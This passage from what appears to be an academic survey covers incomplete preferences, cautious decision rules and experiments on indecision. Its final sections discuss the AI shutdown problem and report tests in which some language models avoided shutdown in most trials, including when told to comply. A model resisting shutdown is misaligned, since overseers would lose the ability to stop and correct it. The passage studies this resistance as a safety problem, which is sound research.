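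The theorem determines her priors after the news but not her weight, which may take any value from 0 to 1, so the first person could value the bet on state 1 at anything from 0.29 to 0.91. Frick and colleagues regard this flexibility as useful because surprising news might change how cautious someone is. But we can predict little about her later choices from the theorem unless we add their condition that her attitude to security stays the same, which keeps the weight at 3/4.

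A weight α below 1 does not prevent reversals. In the three-colour urn, she prefers g to f beforehand whenever α is above 1/2. Once she learns that the ball is not green, f scores 1/3 more than g for every possible weight, so she switches to f even if the weight is allowed to change. A rectangular set of priors makes maxmin dynamically consistent, but Frick and colleagues cite a result that it does not generally do so for this rule.

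### Does behavior owe dynamic consistency?

The decision maker could avoid all these problems by choosing one prior at the start and updating only that. With a single prior, the equation that made the unanimity rule dynamically consistent does the same for her behavior. Bastianello and colleagues acknowledge this option but object that there seems to be no objective way to pick the best expert. This common objection to a single prior is weaker here because she also acts on probabilities she cannot defend when she uses the hull, and some of them contradict what she knows.

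Another option is to give up consequentialism. Faro and Lefort mention work by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff in which a person's updated preference depends on which acts were available and which one she chose. Someone who chose g because it also wins if the ball is green can then stick with g after learning that the ball is not green.

This seems the better way to handle h+ and k. She compares whole plans before the news, chooses h+, and then switches only if she can justify it. After either announcement h+ is worth between 0.1 and 1.1, so her justified preference does not rank it against k, and she keeps h+. In the three-colour urn she keeps g for the same reason. This is Bewley's inertia assumption with the original plan as the status quo.

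Such revisions cannot make the plan worse by her original standard. If she can justify changing from g to f after learning E, then fEg was already justifiably at least as good as g before she learned it, because the unanimity rule is dynamically consistent. By Consistency, fEg also had at least as high a maxmin score. Faro and Lefort are therefore right that dynamic consistency belongs to the justified preference, but dynamic consistency can also guide her behavior if she uses the justified preference to decide when to revise.

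The plan is hard to keep, because a maxmin decision maker who compares the two options afresh after the announcement will want k, just as the farmer whose coin landed on sorghum wanted the lease. Someone who first hears of the urn after the announcement has no earlier plan, so she isn't reversing a decision if she chooses k over h+, and nobody can show her that the choice is wrong.

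## Experiments on indecision, deferral and forced choice

None of this shows that real people have two preferences. If they do, each person should be sure of some rankings and keep to them, and should make other choices only because someone requires her to. Experimenters have mostly looked for this difference by giving people a way to avoid choosing and seeing who takes it.

### What avoiding a choice can mean

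A farmer who cannot rank sorghum and rice might ask for another week, let a coin decide, or go on growing whatever she grew last year. Experimenters have treated each of these as a sign of a gap, but each also has other possible causes:

| Reason for avoiding the choice | Gives up a small bonus to postpone? | Tosses a coin at many different odds? | Keeps a default despite a small bonus on the alternative? |
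|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | no | no | no |
| Expecting to learn more | yes | no | no |
| Liking a hedge | no | yes | no |
| Fear of regret | possibly | yes | yes |
| Effort of thinking | yes | yes | yes |
| A gap | possibly | possibly | possibly |

In the coin column, the experimenter compares a fixed bet with a series of alternatives that improve step by step. A person with a complete preference can be indifferent at only one step, but she might want to hedge at many. A gap in her preference leaves her behavior open, so it yields no definite prediction in any column. Experiments can therefore find gaps only by ruling out the other reasons for her behavior.

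Plain error is another possibility. As Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note, people often choose differently when they face the same risky choice again. One person can also have several reasons at once. *The psychology of doing nothing*, a review of research on decision avoidance, attributes both postponing a decision and favoring the status quo to anticipated regret and difficulty choosing.

### Paying to postpone

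*Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006) used a small bonus to detect gaps in preference, much as Savage used one to test for indifference. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), subjects could commit to a lottery with slightly raised prizes, commit to a slightly raised sum of cash, or give up the bonus and choose between the original lottery and cash a week later. One decision, drawn at random, determined their payment. An indifferent person would take one of the bonuses, so Danan and Ziegelmeyer inferred a gap when someone refused both. They concluded that preferences are significantly incomplete, and that risk aversion is still evident when gaps are allowed for.

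Someone who can rank the options today may still have a good reason to defer the choice for a week, such as a possible need for cash by then. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that inferring incomplete preferences from deferral assumes a link between incompleteness and a wish for flexibility. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that unstable preferences, costly learning or a taste for randomizing could produce the same behavior.

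Costa-Gomes and colleagues removed some of these explanations. At the University of St Andrews, they showed people menus of two to five headsets and analysed the choices of 282 of them. One group of 128 had to choose from every menu, while the other 154 could answer that they were not choosing now. At the end, each person returned to one randomly drawn menu and made a final choice, and one in four received the headset. The experiment ran twice with different costs, which only the winners paid:

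| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | £7 | £8 |
| Cost of having postponed | £1 | £0.50 |
| Cost of changing an earlier choice | £4 | £6 |
| Could try the headsets before the final choice | yes | no |

Postponing gave participants information in the first experiment but not in the second, yet the rates of postponement did not differ significantly. Across both experiments, 35% of those who could postpone did so at least once, and these people postponed at almost half of their menus. The second experiment comes close to isolating an intrinsic reason for waiting, since people were willing to pay for a delay that gave them no new information.

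They may still have wanted time to think, or insurance against a change of mind. For someone who would pay the £6 if she changed her mind, postponing was worth £0.50 if she thought the chance of changing it was above 1 in 12. Some people also postponed for reasons unrelated to gaps in their preferences. In the first experiment, 58 postponed at menus with only one headset, where there was nothing to decide. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis, but including them did not weaken the results.

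In an experiment on disclosing personal data, reported in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), 22% of participants chose to decide later when neither deciding early nor waiting carried a cost. This rose to 61% when deciding early was slightly costly and fell to 14% when waiting was. The rise was much larger than the fall, which the paper interprets as a preference for keeping options open. But the people who stopped deciding early once it carried a small cost may have been nearly indifferent about when to decide. The 14% who waited despite a cost are better evidence of indecision, although they too may have expected to learn something.

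### Does forcing a choice make people less consistent?

If people who cannot rank some options have to choose anyway, their choices may conflict with one another. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that 57% of people who had to choose were fully consistent across the menus, compared with 71% of those who could postpone choosing.

Much of this difference arises because people who postpone make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by simulating people who chose at random from the same menus. Random choice was almost never consistent across all 26 menus, but it was consistent about 10% of the time on the menus where people in the second group had chosen. This correction shrinks the 14-point difference to about 4 points. In a separate experiment with pairs of money lotteries, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no significant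 overall difference between the groups.

A personality questionnaire provides stronger evidence. It asked people how hard they find decisions and how often they put them off. These are the shares of fully consistent people among the third who scored as least indecisive and the third who scored as most indecisive:

| | Least indecisive | Most indecisive |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 70% | 47% |
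| Could postpone | 72% | 78% |

Decisive people were about equally consistent whether or not they could postpone, but indecisive people were much more consistent when they could. We would expect this if indecisive people have more gaps in their preferences and forced choices fill those gaps haphazardly. However, these percentages are not corrected for the number of choices, and people answered the questionnaire after the experiment, so a difficult session may have affected their answers.

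For most people who postponed, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained the whole pattern of choices and delays better than ordinary utility maximization did. Costa-Gomes and colleagues call such behavior "not yet rational", because the person could still extend her ranking to a complete one. They also found some evidence that people who had to choose learned their preferences as they went along, so the difference in consistency may shrink with practice.

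Most experiments let a person select only one option, which makes indifference hard to detect. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which people could select several, with and without forced choice. Stable preferences, which could include indifference, incomparability or both, explained the choices of nearly 60% of subjects well. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) provides tools for testing whether a person's choices fit an incomplete preference when experimenters see only some of the options she would accept.

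### Staying with a default

Under Bewley's inertia assumption, a person who cannot rank two options keeps the one she has. Sautua (2017), in *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, tested this by having people choose between two simple gambles for real stakes, one of which was already theirs. A person might keep her gamble because she cannot rank the two, or because she would regret switching if she lost. Sautua varied the conditions between groups to separate these effects and found that regret and indecision caused by ambiguity were equally important causes of inertia.

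An experimenter who treated every refusal to switch as a gap would therefore find too many gaps. In a companion experiment on diversification, Sautua (2016) found that people spread their bets more under ambiguity than under known risk. The difference came from people who stuck with their original gamble when they could not diversify. He argues that the major theories of choice under ambiguity cannot explain this combination. A maxmin farmer, for example, would diversify to hedge, but she would not care which gamble she started with.

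### Letting chance decide

Cettolin and Riedl gave each subject 21 choices between two urns, with a prize of €15 for drawing a ball of the subject's chosen colour. Subjects knew the contents of one urn, which held 100 red balls in the first choice and had five more replaced with black in each later choice until all 100 were black. The other urn always held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. In each choice, a subject could take either urn or let a fair random device pick one.

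Suppose a subject thinks the unknown urn wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Under the unanimity rule, she cannot rank the urns in the seven choices where the known urn contains 35 to 65 balls of her colour. Under the maxmin rule, she values the unknown urn at 0.3, so she should take the known urn in all seven. The device mixes the unknown urn with a known chance, which gives her no hedge, and its value is halfway between the values of the two urns. She would therefore have a reason to use it only when the known urn contains 30 balls of her colour. Under the α-maxmin rule or a single prior, she would also use it at most once.

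About half of the subjects used the device more than once. To check whether these subjects were making mistakes or treating roughly similar options as equal, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the urn of unknown composition with a sure payment. Almost nobody then used the device repeatedly. Cettolin and Riedl also measured how each subject responded to changes in probability, and found that insensitivity to such changes was too weak to explain the repeated use.

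Another explanation is that people like random devices. A person with a complete preference who uses the device at many different odds must strictly prefer it at most of them, and should be willing to pay something for it. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports that about half of the repeated users behaved as incomplete preferences predict and about a third as a taste for randomizing predicts, while the behavior of the rest fit both. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that the first group was never willing to pay a small amount for the device, while the second always was. About a quarter of all subjects therefore showed signs of gaps in their preferences that a taste for randomizing does not easily explain. Some of them may have liked the device, but not enough to pay the fee.

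Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva found much more randomizing. In *Ranges of Randomization*, people compared a fixed option with a series of others and could randomize in each comparison. Most people randomized in most questions, and over wide ranges. Nearly everyone who switched back and forth in a standard list of choices also had such a range, so this switching may not be a simple mistake. But many of the options were lotteries with known odds, and Cettolin and Riedl found almost no repeated randomizing with such lotteries. Part of the difference may be due to the procedures. Agranov and Ortoleva let people choose the probability themselves, in steps of 0.1, whereas Cettolin and Riedl offered only an even chance and labelled it as indifference.

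Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish incomplete preferences from complete preferences that violate independence. Adeney makes the same criticism of existing experiments in general in *Motivating Mixtures*.

### Separating a gap from a hedge

Halevy and colleagues designed a task to distinguish these explanations. They asked 218 students at the University of Toronto to bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone prefers winning, so a gap could come only from uncertainty about the shapes.

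In each of 12 rounds, the students answered three questions. The first two each asked for a range of winning chances, or a single number, for one of the two bets. If a randomly drawn lottery had a winning chance above the range, the students received the lottery. If its winning chance was below the range, they received the bet. If it was inside the range, a fair toss decided between the lottery and the bet. The third question asked them to choose between the two bets or mix them in any proportion.

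To see how this can reveal a gap, suppose a student reports a range from 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets. At 0.55, she prefers an equal mixture of the left bet and the lottery to the lottery alone, and likewise for the right bet. If she only likes hedging, an equal mixture of these two mixtures should also be at least as good as a 55% chance. It consists of a quarter of each bet and half of the lottery. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the mixture wins with probability

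¼ + ½ × 0.55 = 0.525

This is less than 0.55, so no complete preference that merely values hedging can explain her answers, as long as she considers each question separately and prefers a higher chance of winning.

Students reported at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 43% of those rounds, their answers conflicted with every complete preference that values hedging and meets a weak form of transitivity. When they mixed the two bets, indifference could explain 32% of cases, hedging could explain 38%, and neither could explain the other 30%. If the other assumptions hold, this 30% is a lower bound on the share of cases involving gaps in preference, because someone with a gap can also give answers that happen to fit a complete preference.

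A comparison of squares and rectangles clarifies the distinction between indifference and indecision. Halevy and colleagues used two squares with almost the same areas as two rectangles. Students could compare the squares by the length of one side, but had to combine two lengths to compare the rectangles.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Valued both bets at exactly 0.5 | 50% | 18% |
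| Reported at least one range | 32% | 54% |
| Median response time | 38.7 seconds | 48.4 seconds |

The students were about equally accurate with both pairs, but they treated the squares as a tie more often and were more often unable to settle on a value for the rectangles. They took longer over the rectangles, so they were not just reporting ranges to avoid thinking. Regret does not explain most of the ranges either. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret implies fairly narrow ranges, and 73% of the reported ranges broke its conditions.

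### Asking people whether they know

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, recruited 639 Americans online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. One gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. In each of 50 comparisons, subjects could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or answer that they did not know. They also faced the same comparisons with only the two rankings available. The order of the two versions was random.

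Subjects received $5 and had a one in ten chance of a bonus. If a comparison from the free version determined the bonus, an algorithm used the subject's other answers to choose a gamble for them. The algorithm ignored any comparison marked "I don't know", so subjects had a reason to give this answer when they did not want a choice to count.

Thirty-nine percent of subjects said at least once that they did not know which gamble they preferred, but this answer made up only about 3% of all answers. They seem to have understood it, because when they compared a gamble with itself, 93% said that the two were the same and fewer than 1% said that they did not know. The gambles for which they gave this answer also differed more in their payoffs than those they called equal. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payoffs or made them hard to calculate for 200 new subjects, the share who gave this answer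 at least once rose to 76%.

Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme does not guarantee honest answers, and that someone who strictly prefers a coin toss cannot convey this preference to the algorithm. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that subjects might misunderstand the algorithm, and base their argument on these checks instead.

*Measuring decision confidence* reports two experiments in which people chose between a lottery and a sure payment, stated how confident they were in that choice, and gave the probability with which they would have a random device choose each option. Low confidence does not necessarily indicate a gap in a person's preference, because she may be unsure whether she has correctly identified a slight preference.

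*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that a forced answer looks the same in the data whether the person felt torn or certain, so this difference is lost unless the survey asks about it. For example, one participant in earlier research had to decide whether a kidney should go to someone who would live 10 more years and had one dependent, or to someone who would live 20 more years and had none.

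### Do forced choices respect the rankings people are sure of?

Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment comes closest to testing Consistency, the axiom that justified rankings carry over to behavior. When subjects had ranked one gamble strictly higher with all four answers available, they made the same choice in the forced version 86% of the time and reversed their ranking the other 14%.

Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that many of these reversals come from gaps that people do not notice. If we count the reversals as gaps, 98% of the subjects have incomplete preferences. As evidence, they report a correlation of about 0.8 between how often people reversed their ranking in a comparison and how often others reported a gap there. But random error would also produce such a correlation, because both errors and doubts are more likely when two gambles are close in value. Even when one gamble paid more whatever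 the word was, subjects strictly preferred it only 89% of the time. An error rate of around 10% therefore seems plausible, which makes the 98% figure doubtful.

The reversals also do not strictly refute Consistency. Under Consistency, a maxmin farmer can treat subsidised sorghum and the lease as tied, and so take the lease if she has to pick one. A subject who says she ranks one gamble above another is not claiming that she could prove it to anyone else. The experiment therefore tests something closer to Danan's compatibility condition for strict likings.

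Weaker evidence suggests that the rankings people are sure of are also more consistently transitive. In the forced version, 4.0% of choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of strict rankings in the free version. But doubtful comparisons explain only part of the difference. In forced choice, 29% of violations involved a pair that the subject had elsewhere marked as equal or unknown, compared with 22% of cases without a violation.

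*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) raises a harder problem for models that have a transitive preference at their core. In its portfolio data, failures of completeness and transitivity appear together, while most theories allow only one or the other. The paper suggests developing models in which even strict preferences can form cycles. A justified preference must be transitive, so it could not contain such cycles, but the data record what people chose rather than what they could prove.

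### Do people lean towards certainty when they are unsure?

Caution, the axiom that a constant act is chosen unless the uncertain one is justifiably at least as good, fits poorly with the experiments that allow randomizing. Cettolin and Riedl's known urn is a constant act in the model's sense, so a subject who could not rank it against the unknown urn should have chosen it. About half of the subjects instead repeatedly let chance decide. The axiom also rules out choosing the random device, because that is another uncertain option that the subject cannot show to be as good as the known urn.

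Halevy and colleagues' results seem to fit the maxmin rule even less well. The rule predicts that students will give a single number for each bet, such as 0.3 and 0.3, and that the two numbers will sum to less than one whenever the student is ambiguity averse and has more than one prior. They found this pattern, together with matching choices between the bets, in only 0.5% of rounds. When students gave two single numbers, they mostly behaved like someone with a single prior. When they gave ranges, the average of the four endpoints was usually close to 0.5, as the unanimity rule predicts if people toss a coin whenever they cannot rank two options.

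The students may have been less cautious because they learned during training that the larger shape was equally likely to be on either side, which gave them a sensible probability to use when they could not tell. People betting on the unknown urn have no such information, and Ellsberg's respondents, who had to consider bets of that kind, tended to prefer known odds. But Ellsberg did not ask which comparisons they felt able to make, so we cannot tell from their answers whether they chose the known urn because of a gap in their justified preference.

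There is also little evidence about how people fill gaps when they cannot randomize. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, models people who try to complete their incomplete preferences, and an experiment supports the model. Nielsen and Rigotti's data could be used for a first test of Caution. One of their standard gambles paid $9 or $11, which is almost constant, and another paid $14 or $2. The test would be whether people who said they did not know later leaned towards the steadier gamble.

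### An experiment on both preferences together

No study so far has directly tested the 2010 pair of preferences, since that requires measuring what a person can justify and what she does when she must choose, and testing which axioms link the two. An experiment could do this in two sessions.

In the first session, each subject would compare a bet on an event with unclear odds to a series of lotteries with known chances of winning the same prize. For each pair, she would say whether she can justify the bet, the lottery, or neither, and write down her argument. Other participants with the same information would then read it. She would earn a small reward if they agreed and lose a small amount if they did not, while answering "neither" would cost nothing. This would measure whether she can convince others, not just how confident she feels.

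A week later, without any new information, the participant would face the same pairs again and have to choose, without flipping a coin or postponing. The experimenter would repeat each pair with a few cents added first to one option and then to the other, so that indifference would not be mistaken for a reversal of preference. The experimenter would estimate an error rate from pairs in which one option is plainly better.

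Suppose she can justify the bet against lotteries with a winning chance of up to 30%, and can justify lotteries of 70% or more against the bet. Consistency requires her to follow these rankings in the second session, apart from ties and errors. Her choices between 30% and 70% would then show how she completes the rest:

- Under Caution, she switches to the lottery as soon as its chance exceeds 30%.
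- Under the α-maxmin rule with α = 0.75, she switches at 40%.
- If she acts on a single prior of 0.5, she switches at 50%.
- If she picks without a rule, she has no stable switching point.

A second bet, on the event not happening, would help distinguish a cautious person from a pessimistic one. On the first bet, a person who follows Caution with a range from 0.3 to 0.7 switches at 30%, and so does someone who acts on a single prior of 0.3. On the second bet, the cautious person again switches at 30%, but the person with the single prior switches at 70%.

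The experiment would also need a group that knows the odds of every bet. The 2010 model assumes that these people can rank any two of the bets. Nielsen and Rigotti ran such a comparison with about 300 new subjects, telling half of them that the chance of a verb was 1/3 and the rest that it was 1/2. Still, 37% said at least once that they did not know how to rank two gambles, almost the same share as when the odds were unclear. They seem to have been unsure how much risk they wanted to take.

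## Completing gaps in tastes instead of beliefs

In the 2010 model, gaps come only from unknown probabilities, so it doesn't cover people who know the odds and still cannot rank two gambles. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that incomplete tastes would produce gaps too. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the two sources indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. Someone indecisive only in beliefs has several priors and one utility function, while someone indecisive only in tastes has one prior and several utility functions.

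### Several utility functions in place of several priors

Suppose long records show that the chance of a dry summer is exactly 0.5. Sorghum earns $100 an acre in a dry summer and nothing in a wet one, and the lease pays $36 an acre. The farmer still hesitates, because she does not know how much risk she wants to take. She might value money in proportion to its amount, so that u(m) = m, or value each extra dollar less than the one before, so that u(m) = √m.

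The unanimity rule carries over to this case, with a set U of utility functions in place of the prior set. For two lotteries F and G,

F ≿ G if and only if E_F(u) ≥ E_G(u) for every u in U

where E_F(u) is the expected utility of F according to u. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, describe the functions in U as the ones that the person regards as plausible candidates for her own preferences.

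| Utility function | Sorghum | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| m | 50 | 36 |
| √m | 5 | 6 |

The two functions rank sorghum and the lease differently, so the pair forms a gap. As with gaps in beliefs, a small improvement does not close it. If sorghum earned $110 in a dry summer, its expected utilities would be 55 and about 5.24, and the lease would still rank higher under √m. Sorghum would have to earn $144 before she could justify planting it.

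Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 which preferences have this form. Their theorem, as restated in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021), covers outcomes such as sums of money between a fixed minimum and maximum. A transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence follows the multi-utility rule, for some set of continuous functions, if it is closed. A ranking is closed if, whenever each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. McCarthy and colleagues prove that the weaker kind of continuity in the 2010 model is not enough for this result when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

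The farmer can rank fewer lotteries as she admits more functions. If she admitted every increasing function, she could rank F above G only when, for every sum of money, F gave at least as high a chance as G of exceeding that sum. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

### Choosing by the lowest certainty equivalent

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, complete such a preference much as the 2010 model completes one with several priors. They use the certainty equivalent of a lottery, which is the sure sum that a given utility function rates as equally good:

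c(F, u) = u⁻¹(E_F(u))

Sorghum's certainty equivalent is $50 under m and $25 under √m, since its expected utility under √m is 5 = √25. The cautious rule scores each lottery by its lowest certainty equivalent over U. Sorghum scores 25 and the lease scores 36, so the farmer leases.

They require a cautious completion to be complete and transitive, to rank larger sums of money higher, and to make every lottery equivalent to some sure sum. It must also satisfy versions of Consistency and Default to Certainty in which sure sums of money replace constant acts. Their Theorem 5 shows that a preference that follows the multi-utility rule and always ranks larger sums higher has exactly one cautious completion, which is given by the rule of the lowest certainty equivalent applied to the same set U.

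The proof works as it does for the maxmin rule. Default to Certainty stops the farmer from valuing sorghum above $25, and Consistency stops her from valuing it below $25.

The rule can be as extreme as maxmin. A farmer who admitted every increasing utility function would take $1 for certain over a 99% chance of $100, because some of these functions put nearly all the value of money on the first few cents. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2022), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, answer that the set should contain only the functions that the person takes seriously. This reply is fair for tastes, because nobody can give her a set of admissible tastes the way forecasters can give her a set of probabilities.

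### Gaps that the completion hides

Of the farmer's two functions, √m gives a lower certainty equivalent than m for every risky lottery, so m never affects her score. She therefore chooses exactly like someone who is sure that her utility function is √m, and the mixing test would find no gaps in her behavior. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) helps explain why. It describes a cautious preference as the least risk-averse preference that is at least as risk averse as every member of the set. Since √m is more risk averse than m, the preference that fits this description is √m itself.

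This cannot happen in the 2010 model, where an observer who knows that someone satisfies Consistency and Caution can recover her whole set of priors. A prior that makes sorghum look bad makes rice look good, so no prior is the worst for every act. But one utility function can be the most pessimistic for every lottery, and then the observer cannot recover the others.

Gaps in tastes leave a trace when different functions give the lowest value for different lotteries. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give an example with u₁(m) = −exp(−0.0002m) and u₂(m) = m^0.8. These are the certainty equivalents, in dollars:

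| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

The last two options are the first two with each chance of winning divided by four, so independence requires the same choice in both pairs. The unanimity rule treats the pairs alike by leaving both unranked. The cautious completion treats them differently, picking the sure $3,000 over the 80% chance of $4,000 but the 20% chance of $4,000 over the 25% chance of $3,000.

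Many people make this pair of choices. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite, 80% of 95 subjects took the sure 3,000, and more than half of the subjects chose both the sure 3,000 and the 20% chance of 4,000. Gaps in tastes could therefore explain some of the violations of independence that we would wrongly attribute to vague odds if we used the mixing test.

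But the pattern does not prove that anyone has such gaps. The 2015 paper also starts from a complete preference and adds an axiom called negative certainty independence. Under this axiom, if a lottery is at least as good as a sure sum, it stays at least as good after both are mixed with any third lottery. Together with continuity and a preference for more money, the axiom leads to the same rule. So someone who never had a gap but finds certainty attractive can make all the same choices as someone who fills her gaps cautiously.

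The cautious rule belongs to a broader class of completions that never rank a mixture of two options below the worse of them. Quah and Tang offer a test of whether a person's choices fit any completion in this class. A person who fails the test cannot be following the cautious rule, whatever her utility functions are.

### Why the rule needs certainty equivalents

Taking the lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions, as the maxmin rule does over priors, causes problems when we use it to complete an incomplete preference. *Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni, 2002) gives conditions under which a complete preference over lotteries has this form for some set of utility functions, but there the theorist starts from the person's choices and looks for functions that fit them.

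Suppose the farmer is about to retire and has two options, x, staying on the farm, and y, moving to live near her grandchildren. One utility function reflects her attachment to the land and the other her attachment to her family:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 6 | 2 |
| u₂ | 3 | 5 |
| Lower of u₁ and u₂ | 3 | 2 |
| 0.2 × u₂ | 0.6 | 1 |
| Lower of u₁ and 0.2 × u₂ | 0.6 | 1 |

With the original numbers, she stays on the farm, by 3 to 2. If we multiply u₂ by 0.2, she moves, by 1 to 0.6. The multiplication doesn't change her tastes, because u₂ still ranks every outcome and lottery as before. Her justified preference is the same in both cases, so she cannot use it to decide which scale to use.

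The maxmin rule over priors avoids this problem because every prior applies to the same utility function. Multiplying that function by 0.2 multiplies all the scores by 0.2 and keeps their order. Certainty equivalents solve the problem by converting each utility into dollars before comparing it with any other. If √m becomes 10√m, the expected utility of sorghum rises from 5 to 50, but its certainty equivalent is still $25, because 10√25 = 50.

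A natural alternative is to put all the functions on a common scale by making them agree about the worst and best outcomes. For the farmer's crops, m and 10√m agree at both $0 and $100:

| Utility function | Sorghum | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| m | 50 | 36 |
| 10√m | 50 | 60 |
| Lower of the two | 50 | 36 |

She now plants sorghum, whereas under the rule that used certainty equivalents she leased. The common scale now measures each option by an equally good chance of winning $100, with nothing otherwise, rather than by an equally good sure sum. Sorghum is itself a 50% chance of $100. The lease is as good as a 36% chance under m and a 60% chance under √m. A cautious person uses the lower figure, which is below sorghum's 50%.

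Both yardsticks are fully ranked, because her two functions agree that more money is better and that a higher chance of $100 is better. Each rule favours the options on its own yardstick, because these have one value while everything else is marked down to its lowest value. Sure money seems the more natural fallback when in doubt, and few people would call a gamble on the weather cautious, but this is a judgment about what counts as safe that the unanimity ranking does not contain. She does not have to make that judgment in the 2010 model, because a single utility function ranks all sure outcomes and known lotteries together.

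### When sure outcomes are unranked

The cautious rule can still work when a person cannot rank some sure outcomes, as long as she can value them all in money. In an example from the 2022 paper, someone thinks a coffee mug is worth either $1 or $2, so she cannot rank it against $1.50, although neither option involves risk. Under the cautious rule, the mug counts as $1, so she takes the $1.50.

In that model she applies the rule to changes from what she already has. When she considers selling a mug, the worst case is that it was worth $2, so she asks at least $2 for it, but she will pay at most $1 to buy one. A maxmin farmer who valued whole acts had the same cut-off for buying and selling, which removed this evidence of her gaps. Here the two prices still differ even though the preference is complete.

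Suppose instead that she applied Caution to every sure outcome, not only to money. She cannot show that the mug is at least as good as $1.50, or that $1.50 is at least as good as the mug. Caution would then make each at least as good as the other, so they would tie. By the same argument, the mug would tie with $1.60, and by transitivity $1.50 would tie with $1.60. Default to Certainty is even worse, since it would require her to strictly prefer the mug to $1.50 and $1.50 to the mug. Caution therefore has to favour one class of options, and she must already be able to rank everything in that class.

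The class must also be able to measure the value of everything else. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume that money can make up for any difference between two bundles of goods. For any two bundles, there is a sum that makes the second at least as good as the first when added to it, and no better than the first when taken away from it, according to every utility function. Without this assumption, an option might have no monetary value under some utility functions.

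With several goods and no common unit, a lowest value may not exist. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) defines the certainty equivalent of a random outcome as a set, which is often empty. Even in the farmer's case, no single sum of money is exactly as good as sorghum under both m and √m. She could still pick the lower of two sums, $25, because sums of money can be ranked, but it may not be possible to rank two baskets of goods.

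The farmer's retirement may be a case of this kind. If, according to u₁, no amount of money could make up for leaving the land, she cannot convert both options into dollars, and caution does not tell her what to do. She needs some other rule, and the obvious candidates all have drawbacks:

- She could follow a single utility function. This avoids the problem of scale, but she could no more defend her choice of function than she could defend a single prior.
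- She could add the functions together. With the original numbers x wins by 9 to 7, but if we multiply u₂ by 3, y wins by 17 to 15.
- She could rescale each function to run from 0 to 1 over the options available, and then take the minimum. With only x and y, both score 0. Now add a flat in a distant town, worth −2 under u₁ and 4 under u₂. She would never choose the flat, since y is better under both functions, but its presence raises y's score to 0.5 while x stays at 0.
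- She could keep what she has. She would then stay on the farm, but only because she already lives there.

An artificial agent could face the same difficulty if it has gaps between trajectories of different lengths, meaning courses of events in which it runs for different amounts of time before shutdown. It might know exactly how each trajectory would go and still be unable to rank them, so the instruction to prefer certainty would not settle its choice.

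## Artificial agents designed with gaps about shutdown

Elliott Thornley proposes giving artificial agents gaps of this kind on purpose, as a way to solve the shutdown problem. As Thornley states it in *The Shutdown Problem*, this is the problem of designing an agent that:

- shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button;
- does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

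These requirements are in tension. An agent built to earn money usually earns more the longer it runs, which gives it a reason to stop people from pressing the button. Thornley doubts that training the agent never to tamper with the button would reliably prevent this. Trainers may overlook tampering that is hard to detect, and the agent may learn to avoid only the methods they penalised. It might also behave well only until training ends.

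Some language models already resist shutdown in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so unclear instructions may account for much of it.

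### Why complete preferences cause trouble

Thornley's first theorem, published in 2024, concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing, or try to press it. As Thorstad restates it, the theorem makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It likes a higher chance of the better of two results at least as much as a lower chance.
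- If it is indifferent between two results, it does not care how probability is divided between them.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It does not care whether it tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

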